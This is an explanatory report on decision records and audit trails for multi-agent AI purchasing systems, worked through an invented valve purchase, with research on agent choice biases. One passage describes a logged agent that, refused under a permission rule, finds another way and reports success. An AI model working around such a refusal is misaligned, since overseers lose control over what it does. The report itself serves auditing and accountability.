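# Decision records for commercial systems of AI agents: reconstructing who was considered, who was excluded and who authorised what

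## What a decision record is, and how it differs from a technical trace

An organisation keeps a decision record so that someone who was not there can later establish whom it considered for a contract, a job or a payment, whom it excluded and whom it chose. The record also shows which agent did so, under which rule and on whose authority. An agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

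Firms increasingly combine several agents into one system. One agent divides up a task, and others search, screen, compare or negotiate, each working on what the previous one passed along. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for governing them. A choice that was once documented in memos and remembered by a few people may now leave little record besides logs.

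A log is a file of time-stamped events that software writes while it runs. Agent developers mostly rely on the technical trace, a time-ordered log of model calls, tool calls and messages that they use for debugging. Its entries, called spans, are nested to show which call triggered which. An audit trail is for a different reader. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with owners, approvals and waivers. The paper's own audit trail follows a model through training, adaptation and deployment. The trade publication TechTarget draws a distinction closer to an agent's daily work, between an audit trail, which shows that somebody approved a step, and a "decision trail", which also shows what evidence was available, what the approver actually saw and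 which policy applied.

### A purchase of valves

In this invented example, a manufacturer needs industrial valves and has 240 suppliers in its registry. An orchestrating agent assigns the tasks. A search agent queries the registry and returns 60 suppliers, and a screening agent removes 45 of them. Of the remaining 15, six quote before the time limit. Three of the six quotes reach a manager, and a negotiating agent orders from one supplier for 186,000 euros. Six months later, supplier K, one of the 45 removed at screening, asks why it was excluded.

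To deal with K's letter properly, somebody at the manufacturer has to be able to answer six questions.

1. Which suppliers could the manufacturer have chosen, and at which step did each one cease to be a candidate?
2. Which policy, contract term or law governed that step, and in which version?
3. Which agent took the step, and who had passed it the task?
4. What had the principal authorised that agent to do, within what limits and for how long? Such an authorisation is a mandate.
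5. When could a person with the authority, the information and enough time still have changed the outcome?
6. What could the manufacturer still undo, until when, through whom and at what cost?

A trace of the screening step might look like this, with field names shortened from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces:

```
09:14:02  invoke_agent  screening-agent
            agent.version 2.3
            input_tokens 48210    output_tokens 1935
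09:14:03    execute_tool  get_supplier_profiles   call_07
09:14:21    execute_tool  save_shortlist          call_08
```

These are the default settings. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless a user turns on recording for them, because such content is bulky and often sensitive. With recording on, the trace also holds the agent's instructions and messages, the 60 supplier numbers passed to the first tool call and the 15 passed to the second.

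A decision record of the same nineteen seconds could read as follows, where "considered set" means the suppliers still under consideration when the step begins.

```
purchase        V-17, industrial valves; step: screening
time            3 March 2026, 09:14:21
considered set  60 suppliers (list attached)
kept            15 (list attached)
excluded        45, one entry each. Entry for supplier K:
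  rule          SC-7, version 4, in force from 1 March 2026:
                pressure-test certificate valid on day of screening
  value used    certificate expired 28 February 2026
                (supplier registry, copy of 2 March)
acting agent    screening agent 2.3; task from orchestrating agent
mandate         M-112, from head of purchasing, 1 January to 30 June:
                may drop suppliers under rules SC-1 to SC-9; may not order
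intervention    purchasing manager, until quote requests go out at 12:00;
                has the list of 45 and the rule for each
reversibility   manager can still invite K until quotes close on
                10 March, at no cost
```

| K's question | Trace, default settings | Trace with content recorded | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was K a candidate at this step? | Nothing | Yes, K is among the 60 | Yes |
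| Did K drop out here? | Nothing | Yes, K is missing from the 15 | Yes |
| Under which rule? | Nothing | Perhaps, if the instructions quote it | SC-7, version 4 |
| Which agent did it? | Screening agent 2.3 | Screening agent 2.3 | Screening agent 2.3, on a task from the orchestrating agent |
| On whose authority? | Nothing | Nothing | Head of purchasing, mandate M-112 |
| Could a person have put K back? | Nothing | Nothing | The purchasing manager, until noon |
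| Until when could the firm undo it? | Nothing | Nothing | 10 March |

The entry for the value used may matter most to K. If K renewed its certificate on 27 February and the registry copy was out of date, K can see from it which fact to dispute.

Several published designs include part of this information. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives a sample record with six entries: a code that identifies the proposed action, the policy version, a digest of the system's state, the decision, the time, and a link to the previous record. These are enough to check whether one action was permitted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record of who acted, under what authority, on which resources, under what policy and with what outcome. This covers the agent, the mandate and the rule, but has no obvious place for the 180 suppliers that the search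 never returned, because no agent acted on them. The closest match is the "decision artifact" in *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), which includes the candidates, the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

### What an audit needs

Whether K gets an answer depends on arrangements that the manufacturer made before K wrote. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence. K's letter starts an audit, but an audit in September cannot make up for auditability that the system lacked in March.

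They say an audit should end in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability.

Action recoverability is the extent to which a record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to rebuild them. Nian and colleagues measure it by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Suppose each of the 45 exclusions counts as an action, and rebuilding one takes six fields (supplier, time, agent, rule, version and value used). A trace with content recorded, but without the rule in the instructions, yields all 45 exclusions and three fields for each. Coverage is then 45/45, or 1, and fidelity is 3/6, or 0.5, so a firm that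 reported only coverage would hide the missing fields.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers. If the manager spent two days over the three quotes and nothing recorded it, the record covers four of the purchase's five phases and has a two-day gap. Nian and colleagues concede that this measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. K would face this problem immediately, because a record that contains no human review of the 45 exclusions does not show whether the manager never looked at them or looked without it being recorded.

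Policy checkability is the share of policies for which a machine can determine compliance from the record. Responsibility attribution means recovering the whole chain from the program that acted back to the principal, here from the screening agent through the orchestrating agent to the head of purchasing. Evidence integrity ranges from no protection to digitally signed entries.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. For example, a complete log can still be open to silent editing. They offer no formal proof that the list of five is complete, have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and leave open how high a score is high enough. A purchase raises a further difficulty because the framework starts from actions, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals. When the search agent returned 60 suppliers, nothing happened to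 the other 180 that would naturally be called an action, so a log of actions can get a full score without including them. The manufacturer could choose to count exclusions as actions, since each deployment can define which actions count.

### One missing field

*Auditable Agents* proves a limit on which policies can be checked from a record. Take a policy that a machine can check, such as a rule that an order needs prior approval. If a field needed for the check is missing from every log entry that could supply it, the policy is undecidable from the record. This is because the check needs all of its fields, although they can come from different steps of the run. The result holds however many events the log contains.

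In K's case the policy might be that the screening agent may drop a supplier only if the certificate rule in force that morning disqualified it. *F* then contains the supplier, the date, the certificate's expiry date and the version of the rule. Suppose that version 3 allowed thirty days' grace after expiry, version 4 abolished the grace period, and K's certificate had expired three days earlier. The agent was then entitled to drop K under version 4 but not under version 3. If the trace of the whole purchase has 4,000 spans and none of them records the version in force, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent was entitled to drop K, and more spans without the version would not help. The same is true for every other supplier whose certificate had expired within the previous thirty days.

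Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. It matters in practice because somebody sets the list of fields before the first event occurs, usually with debugging in mind.

Applying the proposition requires two refinements. First, it covers only a field that is missing everywhere. If the record includes the certificate date for supplier J and for nobody else, the field is in the union and the proposition no longer applies, yet K's date is still missing. An auditor therefore has to run the test separately for each excluded supplier, with *S* limited to the entries that bear on that supplier. Second, "needed" has to be read narrowly, because a missing field makes a question undecidable only where the answer depends on it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats incomplete logs in a finer way, with hospital privacy rules as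 its application. It marks each elementary statement as true, false or unknown and works out the value of the whole policy from the parts. A policy of the form "A and B" is false if either part is false. If dropping K required both a valid rule and a valid mandate, and the record showed that the mandate had lapsed, then the exclusion broke the policy whatever the missing rule version was.

### Yes, no and undecidable

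An auditor can therefore answer a question about a past decision with "yes", "no" or "undecidable". "Undecidable" is correct when the surviving records fit both a yes and a no.

Garg and colleagues give several reasons why a log may not settle a question. The answer may depend on human judgement or on the future, the relevant fact may be in a log at another site, or the log may omit past moments altogether. Their method checks what it can and returns the remainder as a shorter policy, which the auditor checks when more evidence arrives. New evidence can resolve an unknown, but it cannot reverse an answer that the log has already settled. The remainder can be large even with a good log. They estimated that a machine could settle every elementary statement in only 17 of the 84 clauses on sending patient data in the American health privacy rule.

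A question is thus "undecidable" only relative to a particular body of records. If the manufacturer's document system holds dated copies of rule SC-7, adding them to the evidence quickly settles K's question. If someone overwrote version 3 and kept no dates, nothing will settle it. Nian and colleagues likewise argue that analysis after the event can sometimes infer a fact from what survives, but cannot produce a field that left no trace. They tested their own technique, which hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. After they removed every agent identifier, it still attributed 21 to 24% correctly, against at most about 4% for the baselines. This helps an auditor identify which agent wrote a passage, but it doesn't show which version of SC-7 applied.

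*Operational Identity* (2026), which sets out an audit procedure with the verdicts pass, fail and indeterminate, forbids filing the third answer under the first. An indeterminate result is treated as an unexamined case, because otherwise a system that nobody can examine would pass for one that conforms. This distinction is easily lost when a compliance officer finds no proof that the screening agent broke a rule and writes "no breach found", which K will read as "we acted correctly".

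### Whether a full trace already contains the decision record

An engineer might object that the firm should simply record everything. If it keeps every prompt, reply and tool result, it can answer any later question by searching the trace. The decision record would then be a view of data the firm already has, and a separate record would only add a second version of events that might conflict with the original.

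Existing work supports this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph and derives the evidence behind each conclusion as a projection of that graph, which comes close to what the engineer has in mind. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a working system, Raven-Agent, which trades on prediction markets and archives the markets it scanned, the candidates it filtered out, its probability estimates and its grounds for the final three recommendations. A reader can recover the considered set from that archive alone. A trace with the right contents can therefore serve as a decision record, whatever it is called.

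Most traces, however, contain much less. The default settings already described are evidence of this, as is *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. In one of its examples, an agent tries to publish a summary, is refused under a named permission rule, announces a different approach and reports success. The log includes that rule, which is more than K would get from many systems. But it doesn't include the full text of the agent's prompt, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent's instructions allowed it to look for a way around the refusal.

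Even if the manufacturer did record every word, the trace would contain only what passed through the run, which leaves out several of the six answers. OpenTelemetry's field for search results holds the documents that the search returned, so it would include the 60 suppliers but not the 180. Identifying the 180 requires the registry as it stood on that day, and by September it will have changed. The mandate may be in a letter from the head of purchasing, and the noon deadline in a calendar. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide fields for an agent's name, version, model and token counts, but none for a mandate, an applicable rule or a rejected candidate. Wang, Sun and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, treat permission information as a separate category, so recording the agent's identity is not enough to meet it. They conclude that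 detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

The engineer's "view" is also partly an interpretation. The full trace might show K's profile, followed eighteen seconds later by a shortlist without K, but not show why K was left out. The expired certificate in the profile is a natural explanation, but the profile also contained a price band, a location and a delivery record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn against inferring justification from sequence, since a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. *Atlas* (2026), on long research runs by agents, similarly criticises linear logs for leaving readers to work out how the choices were connected. *LEDGER* (2026), a system that builds graphs from agent transcripts, stores what it captured separately from what it inferred, so that a reviewer can tell them apart. A view assembled in September would need the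 same separation.

The only direct comparison comes from Chernov, who tried to answer six audit questions from two kinds of record of the same decisions, taken from a library of policies for managing cloud software. Chernov could answer all six from the decision artifact but only two from an admission log, which notes whether each proposal passed. This is weaker evidence than the score suggests, because Chernov designed both the artifact and the questions, did not measure how candidates got onto the list, and used a much less detailed log than the complete trace the engineer has in mind. The test does support the claim that a log of verdicts on single proposals will not name the alternatives.

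So the engineer is right that one file can serve both purposes, provided someone decides beforehand to record the registry snapshot, the rule version, the mandate and the deadlines in it. Recording these need not slow the agents much. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and stores the arguments, the result and the policy decision. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Even Aegis reliably records only the program that made the call, not the whole chain of agents above it, so K would still not know for certain who had started the screening agent.

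## Who was considered and who was excluded

K was one of 239 suppliers in the registry that did not get the valve order. Any of the other 238 could write the same letter, and most would be harder for the manufacturer to answer, because no rule removed those suppliers and no agent looked at them.

A record of exclusions has to start from a reference population, a declared list, fixed at a stated time, of everyone the principal could have chosen. Here it is the registry of 240 suppliers. Each step of the purchase narrows the previous set: the suppliers retrieved, those still eligible, those that responded, those shown to the manager, and the one chosen. An exclusion is any event, deliberate or not, after which the manufacturer can no longer choose a member of the reference population unless someone puts it back. Such events include a deadline that passes unnoticed.

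Each set is contained in the previous one, so every losing supplier drops out at exactly one step, and the number of losing suppliers is 180 + 45 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 239.

| Step | In | Out | Lost | Criterion to record | Reason to record for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 240 | 60 | 180 | Query text, sort order, result limit | No match, or past the limit |
| Screening | 60 | 15 | 45 | Rules SC-1 to SC-9 | Rule broken and value used |
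| Request for quotes | 15 | 6 | 9 | Deadline and how the firm set it | No answer, late, declined or unreachable |
| Ranking | 6 | 3 | 3 | Scoring method, number of places | Score and rank |
| Final choice | 3 | 1 | 2 | Grounds for choosing | Comparison with the winner |

All five steps need the same fields: the query or criterion, its version, the agent that applied it, the identifiers of the suppliers going in and coming out, and a reason for each supplier dropped. Counts alone are not enough. Suppose the 60 profiles were too long for the screening agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the software dropped the last eight without warning. The records would still show 60 suppliers leaving the search and 15 leaving the screening. Only comparing the 60 identifiers that left the search with the 52 that entered the screening would reveal that eight suppliers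 were lost between the two steps, where no rule applied.

The sets stop being nested when a candidate returns or joins late. The manager can invite K again until 10 March, and could also add a firm that was never in the registry, such as one from a trade fair. Each addition needs its own entry with a name, a time and a reason. Otherwise the record may end with a winner that appears in none of the earlier sets.

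### How suppliers drop out

Screening produces the clearest exclusions because there is a written rule for each, as there is for K's, although that rule may not have been the agent's real reason.

It is less clear why the search left out 180 suppliers. Suppose the search agent asked the registry for suppliers in the category "industrial valves" that deliver to Germany, and 71 matched. The other 169 did not match. Most of them sell bearings or paint and were rightly left out, but they include a valve maker whose registry entry still carries an old code for pipe fittings. The remaining 11 of the 180 matched, but the search tool cut them because it returns at most 60 results. It sorts results by date of last order, so suppliers that had never sold to the manufacturer came last and were cut first. The sort order and result limit had much the same effect as a rule against new suppliers, though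 nobody wrote one.

Nine suppliers did not quote in time, but "timed out" may be the wrong label for some of them. Perhaps five never answered, two quoted a day late, one declined to deal with a software agent, and one's website blocked the request before any person saw it. Such blocking is common on consumer sites. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited 555 merchant sites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of the 35 travel sites. They also assessed four large merchants in more detail, and three of these blocked both programs from the pages with the actual offers. An AI assistant using an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step, could read those pages at all three. These findings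 don't give a rate for valve makers, but they do show that a supplier's site may admit one kind of agent and block another, possibly without its sales staff knowing.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also score such barriers in a way that a purchase record could copy. They count a blocked page as a failure of access and everything behind it as unknown. The manufacturer never learned the price or delivery date of the supplier with the blocked website, so the record should list both as "unknown" rather than as reasons for excluding the supplier.

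Three quotes arrived in time but ranked too low to reach the manager. Whether a quote is passed on depends on the other quotes' scores and the number of places, so the reason recorded for the fourth-placed supplier has to include all six scores and the decision to pass on three. The remaining two excluded suppliers were among those three but lost to the winner. Their entries must name who made that choice, since both the manager and a negotiating agent handled the quotes that were passed on.

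### Exclusions that leave no event to log

A log of actions omits the 180 suppliers that the search never returned, and it can omit other exclusions too. No code writes an entry when a row fails to match a query, a result falls past the page limit, a profile lies beyond the context window, or an agent sees a supplier in a list and never contacts it. A missed deadline also creates no entry unless a developer set a timer. The manufacturer could therefore log every event and still have no entry for 185 of its 239 exclusions (the 180 at the search and the five suppliers that never answered).

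Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, describes the same gap for permissions. Audit systems mostly record what an agent did, so a refused request or an unused approval leaves no record. Bradley B proposes recording the decision instead of the action, with each control point writing a signed record whenever it allows or refuses something. Refusals get the same protection as approvals. For waiting periods, Bradley B adds that software should write an entry both when it enters and when it leaves any state that someone may later need to ask about.

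In the valve purchase, the software would write fifteen entries at noon on 3 March, each marked "awaiting quote until 10 March". Six would close with a quote and the other nine with an expiry, a refusal or an error. If the software crashed on 5 March, a reviewer could still see from the fifteen open entries which suppliers the manufacturer had been waiting for.

B also recommends recording the rule behind a deadline, for example "twice the time suppliers usually take to quote", because nobody can check a date alone against the work it governs. Deadlines do not affect everyone equally. In a measurement that B cites from a mailing list, too short a deadline cut off roughly three quarters of long-running work. A seven-day limit would exclude every supplier that makes valves to order and needs ten days to price them. If the record includes the quoting time that the manufacturer assumed, such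 a supplier can dispute that figure.

The proposal covers only part of the purchase. The decisions in B authorise an agent's actions, so using the same form for dropping a supplier goes a step beyond B's text. B also acknowledges that its model does not cover systems that never ask for a decision. No agent asked for permission to leave out the 180 suppliers, so there was no request to refuse and no state to enter.

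The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that circulates in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. B submitted it as an individual in August 2026. It expires on 14 February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and until then it can properly be cited only as work in progress.

### Where the list of candidates ends

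The search therefore needs a different remedy, usually a dated copy of the registry (a snapshot) stored with the exact query. For the valves, the entry might look like this.

```
step            search
time            3 March 2026, 09:13:40
population      supplier registry, copy of 2 March, 240 suppliers
query           category = "industrial valves"
                and delivers_to = "Germany"
order, limit    date of last order, newest first; first 60
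acting agent    search agent 1.4, using registry search 1.8
returned        60 (list attached, in order)
not returned    169 without a match, 11 past the limit
```

In September a reviewer can load the copy, rerun the query and compare the first 60 of the 71 matches with the stored list. The reviewer can then find the 180 by subtraction, and can see that the valve maker with the wrong category code was in the registry and which field excluded it from the matches. This works only if the agent searched that same copy. If it searched the live registry while the firm saved a copy each night, a supplier that corrected its code at eight that morning would appear in the wrong group.

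The method is weaker when a language model proposes the candidates from memory. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated each request 40 times with web search turned off, which gave 1,200 lists. The same request did not always produce the same brands, so rerunning a stored query yields a new sample and cannot recover the original list. Repeated runs can only estimate how likely the model is to include a supplier. If a supplier appears in none of 40 repeats, its true rate of inclusion is very likely below about 7%, but that doesn't establish what happened on 3 March, so the firm has to store the list that the model returned.

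The wording of the query matters just as much. The tool brand Craftsman appeared in none of the lists when Malthouse and colleagues named only the category, in 35.4% when they described a buyer's needs, and in 81.3% when they used phrases from the brand's marketing. For the clothing brand L.L.Bean, the figures were 0%, 5.4% and 88.5%. An orchestrating agent often rephrases the purchasing department's task before passing it on, so the record should include the words that reached the model.

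Malthouse and colleagues could see these omissions only because they had drawn up their list of competing brands from market data. A list built from the models' answers would have lacked the brands that no model names. The manufacturer faces the same problem. If it uses the 60 retrieved suppliers as its reference population, the 180 disappear from the record and the totals still add up. The firm should therefore take the population from a source other than the search and fix it before the search begins.

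Even then, no fact about the purchase settles who "could have been considered". Malthouse and colleagues added brands that had turned up in trial runs with the models, because the market data did not include them. The manufacturer's registry omits valve makers that never applied to join, firms that applied and failed, and firms that will open next month, and one could argue for including any of these. Somebody therefore has to declare a boundary, date it and give a reason for it. A firm outside the boundary can then see that the manufacturer never considered it, and can dispute the boundary.

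The snapshot does not work for open-web search, because the population would be every page that the search engine could have returned. The engine's index belongs to another company and changes constantly, and results can depend on where the request came from. The manufacturer can store the query, the results in order, the time and the text of each page the agent read, but not what the engine left out, so usually no one can tell whether a given supplier could have appeared in the results.

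A partial remedy is to draw up a list before searching, such as the members of a trade association, and record whether the search found each one. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues work this way. They fix their tests before visiting a site, so a page they cannot open stays in the results as an unknown. For every observation they store the time, the exact excerpt and the identity the program presented. They began storing the network location the program visited from only after their pilot, so nobody can recover it from the pilot's records.

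### Why-not provenance

Database researchers have studied K's question in another form, asking why a query's result lacks a row that the user expected. They call the answer why-not provenance, where provenance means the documented history of a piece of data. The basic method traces the missing row through the query's operations, in order, to the one that dropped it.

Naja, Moreau and Rogers, in *Provenance of Decisions in Emergency Response Environments*, applied the idea to choices made by software agents. They used a simulated city after an earthquake, where each ambulance agent heads for the nearest trapped civilian, however badly others are hurt. One of their test questions is why nobody rescued C2, a civilian who died. To answer it, they go through every agent's successive target lists and use algorithms by Chapman and Jagadish to find the lists without C2. An agent may never have learned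 that C2 existed, or may have known but always had someone closer to save. The difference matters to a grieving family and to whoever redesigns the system. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure how often the answers are right.

With nested sets on file, the same procedure takes a few seconds for any of the 239 suppliers. K is among the 60 that entered screening but not the 15 that passed. The valve maker with the old code is in the registry copy but not among the 71 matches. Testing the two conditions separately shows that it met the delivery condition but not the category condition.

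The procedure finds only the step at which a supplier dropped out. If the valve maker also had an expired certificate, a correct code would have got it only as far as the screening. If the screening had run before the search, the record would give the certificate as the reason. A reviewer also cannot determine whether a supplier that dropped out at the search would otherwise have won, however good the record is. That would require putting the supplier back and running the later steps, which need a quote that the supplier never made.

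### How agents narrow a choice

The registry search applies a fixed filter, but at later steps a language model chooses whom to contact and whose offer to accept. Several experiments have measured how models make these choices.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searches for a business, such as a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating, and gets results in pages of ten. It then decides which businesses to write to, receives proposals and pays for one. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many results they got. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more businesses as the list grew. Longer lists did not lead to better purchases. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the customers'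 total benefit (the value of a suitable order minus its price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Across the models, customers' agents accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Even GPT-4.1, which compared proposals the most, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. In this report's terms, the later businesses dropped out at a step no one had designed as a filter.

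In a negotiation reproduced in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The selling agent, which had no special training, negotiated only with the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40. It never replied to the other two, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. A log of that sale would contain all three bids and no rejection. This is only one transcript, but it shows that an agent can exclude a buyer by not replying.

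A product's position on a page can also affect whether an agent picks it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random and varied prices, ratings and labels, with 500 versions for each product category. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if the same product was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the right. Position effects persisted when the models received a plain ranked list instead of a page, and when they were instructed to ignore position. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top.

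These two studies disagree on one point, the effect of position. Bansal and colleagues also varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among them. The same models showed strong position effects in the mock shop. The most likely explanation is the difference in task, since an agent that writes to businesses and waits for answers has more information than one that picks from a single page. A firm therefore cannot assume that a published bias figure for its model applies to its own purchases.

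Two studies from 2026 suggest that position matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of matched products. It chose the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as buyers. These made 166,320 choices among ten data tools whose order changed with every question, while sellers' agents kept rewriting the tools' descriptions to attract more buyers. In most of these markets the buyers took the first tool 8 to 25% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In the markets where the sellers had copied each other until the descriptions were alike, the share rose to between 61 and 79%. Buyers of Amazon data in those markets got a usable answer about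 30% of the time, down from almost 90%.

So the newer models mostly chose on content, and fell back on order when the options were too similar to separate that way. This is awkward for purchasing, because six quotes for a standard industrial valve may well look alike. A familiar name can also influence the choice. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which models chose among ten products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Invented names are an extreme case, but a supplier new to the market is in a similar position.

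Besides the candidates' identifiers, a decision record should include the order in which the agent saw them, when each quote arrived and when the agent stopped comparing. It should include the exact model version, since an update can reverse a preference. It should also include the text of each offer as the agent read it, because a link may lead to something else a week later. Tang and colleagues found that sellers' agents rewrote their descriptions in 77 to 100% of their turns.

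With these fields, the manufacturer can test whether order decided the outcome. Suppose the three quotes that reached the manager were also the first three to arrive. There are 20 ways to pick three quotes from six, so chance would produce this match in one purchase out of 20. A single match is weak evidence, but eight matches in ten purchases would be hard to explain by chance. Suppliers who reply quickly may also be better suppliers. To separate the two explanations, the firm can give the same six quotes to the same model version several times in shuffled order and see whether the shortlist changes. It should do so soon, because providers withdraw old versions.

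Averages over many purchases will not reveal a bias toward whichever option is listed first. Buecheler and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the first option looks neutral once the order is balanced, because each of the two products is then chosen half the time. The record of each decision therefore has to include the order in which the options were presented.

### What it costs to keep

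Writing 239 entries for every purchase takes little storage. An entry with the supplier's identifier, the step, the rule and its version, the value used, the agent and the time fits into about 300 bytes, so one purchase takes 239 × 300 = 71,700 bytes. A very large buyer that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would store 717 megabytes a day, or about 262 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

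Ordinary debugging data takes up more space than the exclusion table. The screening agent in the example read 48,210 tokens (word fragments). At roughly four bytes each, the input for that one call takes up about 193 kilobytes, 2.7 times the size of the table's 239 rows. A firm that already stores its agents' prompts cannot plausibly object to the size of the table.

The registry copy adds little data if the firm takes one each day and all purchases refer to it. At 2 kilobytes per supplier, each copy is 480 kilobytes. The firm also doesn't need to store the 180 rows for the search, since anyone can compute them from the query and the copy. That leaves 59 rows per purchase and 177 megabytes a day.

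The objection is stronger for very large populations. At the same rate of decisions, an agent shopping in a marketplace with a million products would generate 3 terabytes of rows a day. The firm then has to rely on the snapshot and the query for products the search did not return, and keep individual rows only from the first list that an agent read. If a model rather than a fixed filter produced that list, the firm will not be able to give a reason for each product left off it.

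## Which rules applied, and whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

The decision record gives a rule and a value as the reason K was left out. How far K can check that reason depends on what made the decision. If ordinary code compared a date with a limit, anyone with the code, the date and the limit can repeat the comparison and get the same result. But if a language model read 60 profiles and returned 15, nobody can recompute the choice that way. The manufacturer can describe what the model received, what it returned and what it wrote about its choice, and can test how the model reacts to similar inputs.

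Many steps fall between the two. The screening agent is a language model with rules SC-1 to SC-9 in its instructions. If it reads a rule and K's profile and leaves K off the shortlist, that decision is the model's judgement about the rule. A reviewer can still work out what the rule required, and so whether K should have been on the list, but can't infer that the agent applied the rule. The rule determines the outcome only if the manufacturer has code make the comparison and the agent pass on the result.

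Even then, the inputs can depend on the agent's judgement. Suppose the agent takes K's expiry date from a scanned certificate that reads 04/07/2026. In Germany that means 4 July, but if the agent reads it as an American date, it will enter 7 April, and the code will calculate correctly from the wrong date. The record therefore needs both the scan and the date the agent took from it.

### What to record about a rule

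Suppose K had renewed its certificate in time, so that rule SC-7 no longer excludes it. The manufacturer wants the valves delivered on 20 April, and the new certificate expires 75 days later, on 4 July 2026. Another rule, SC-3, requires a certificate to stay valid for a minimum period after delivery, which is 90 days in version 7 and 60 days in version 8. The head of purchasing adopts version 8 on 3 March, the day of the screening, and the screening software excludes K under SC-3.

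| Field | Entry for K |
|---|---|
| Text and code | The wording of SC-3 and the program that counts the days |
| Version | 7 |
| Time in force | Start and end, to the minute, and which purchases the version covers |
| Inputs | Delivery 20 April (purchase request); expiry 4 July (certificate scan) |
| Result | 75 days, minimum 90: excluded |
| Exceptions | None; list of waivers as of 09:14 |
| Precedence | Marketplace rules before the buyer's own; no marketplace rule on this point |

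The first row includes both text and code because they can differ. SC-3 is worded in "days". If the program counts working days, K's certificate outlasts delivery by only 54 working days, before subtracting public holidays, and K fails under version 8 as well. Someone who reads only the policy document would conclude that K passes under that version.

The record also needs to show where the delivery date came from. No supplier has quoted at this stage, so the date must be the one the manufacturer asked for. If the purchasing department had asked for delivery 15 days earlier, K would have had exactly 90 days and passed under either version.

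Most of the difficulty is in establishing when each version of the rules was in force. If a version is dated only "3 March", a reader can't tell whether it applied to a screening at 09:14 that morning.

| What the firm recorded about version 8 | Version that governed at 09:14 | Was it right to exclude K? |
|---|---|---|
| In force from 14:00 | 7 | Yes |
| In force from 08:00; the software loaded it at 10:00 | 8 | No |
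| In force from 08:00, for purchases opened after that; this one opened on 2 March | 7 | Yes |
| Adopted on 3 March | 7 or 8 | Undecidable |

A standing convention on when policies take effect would easily settle the doubt in the last row. If the firm's policies always take effect at midnight after their adoption, the date is enough to establish that version 7 governed the whole of 3 March. Without such a convention, it is unclear which version applied to any supplier whose certificate expires 60 to 89 days after delivery.

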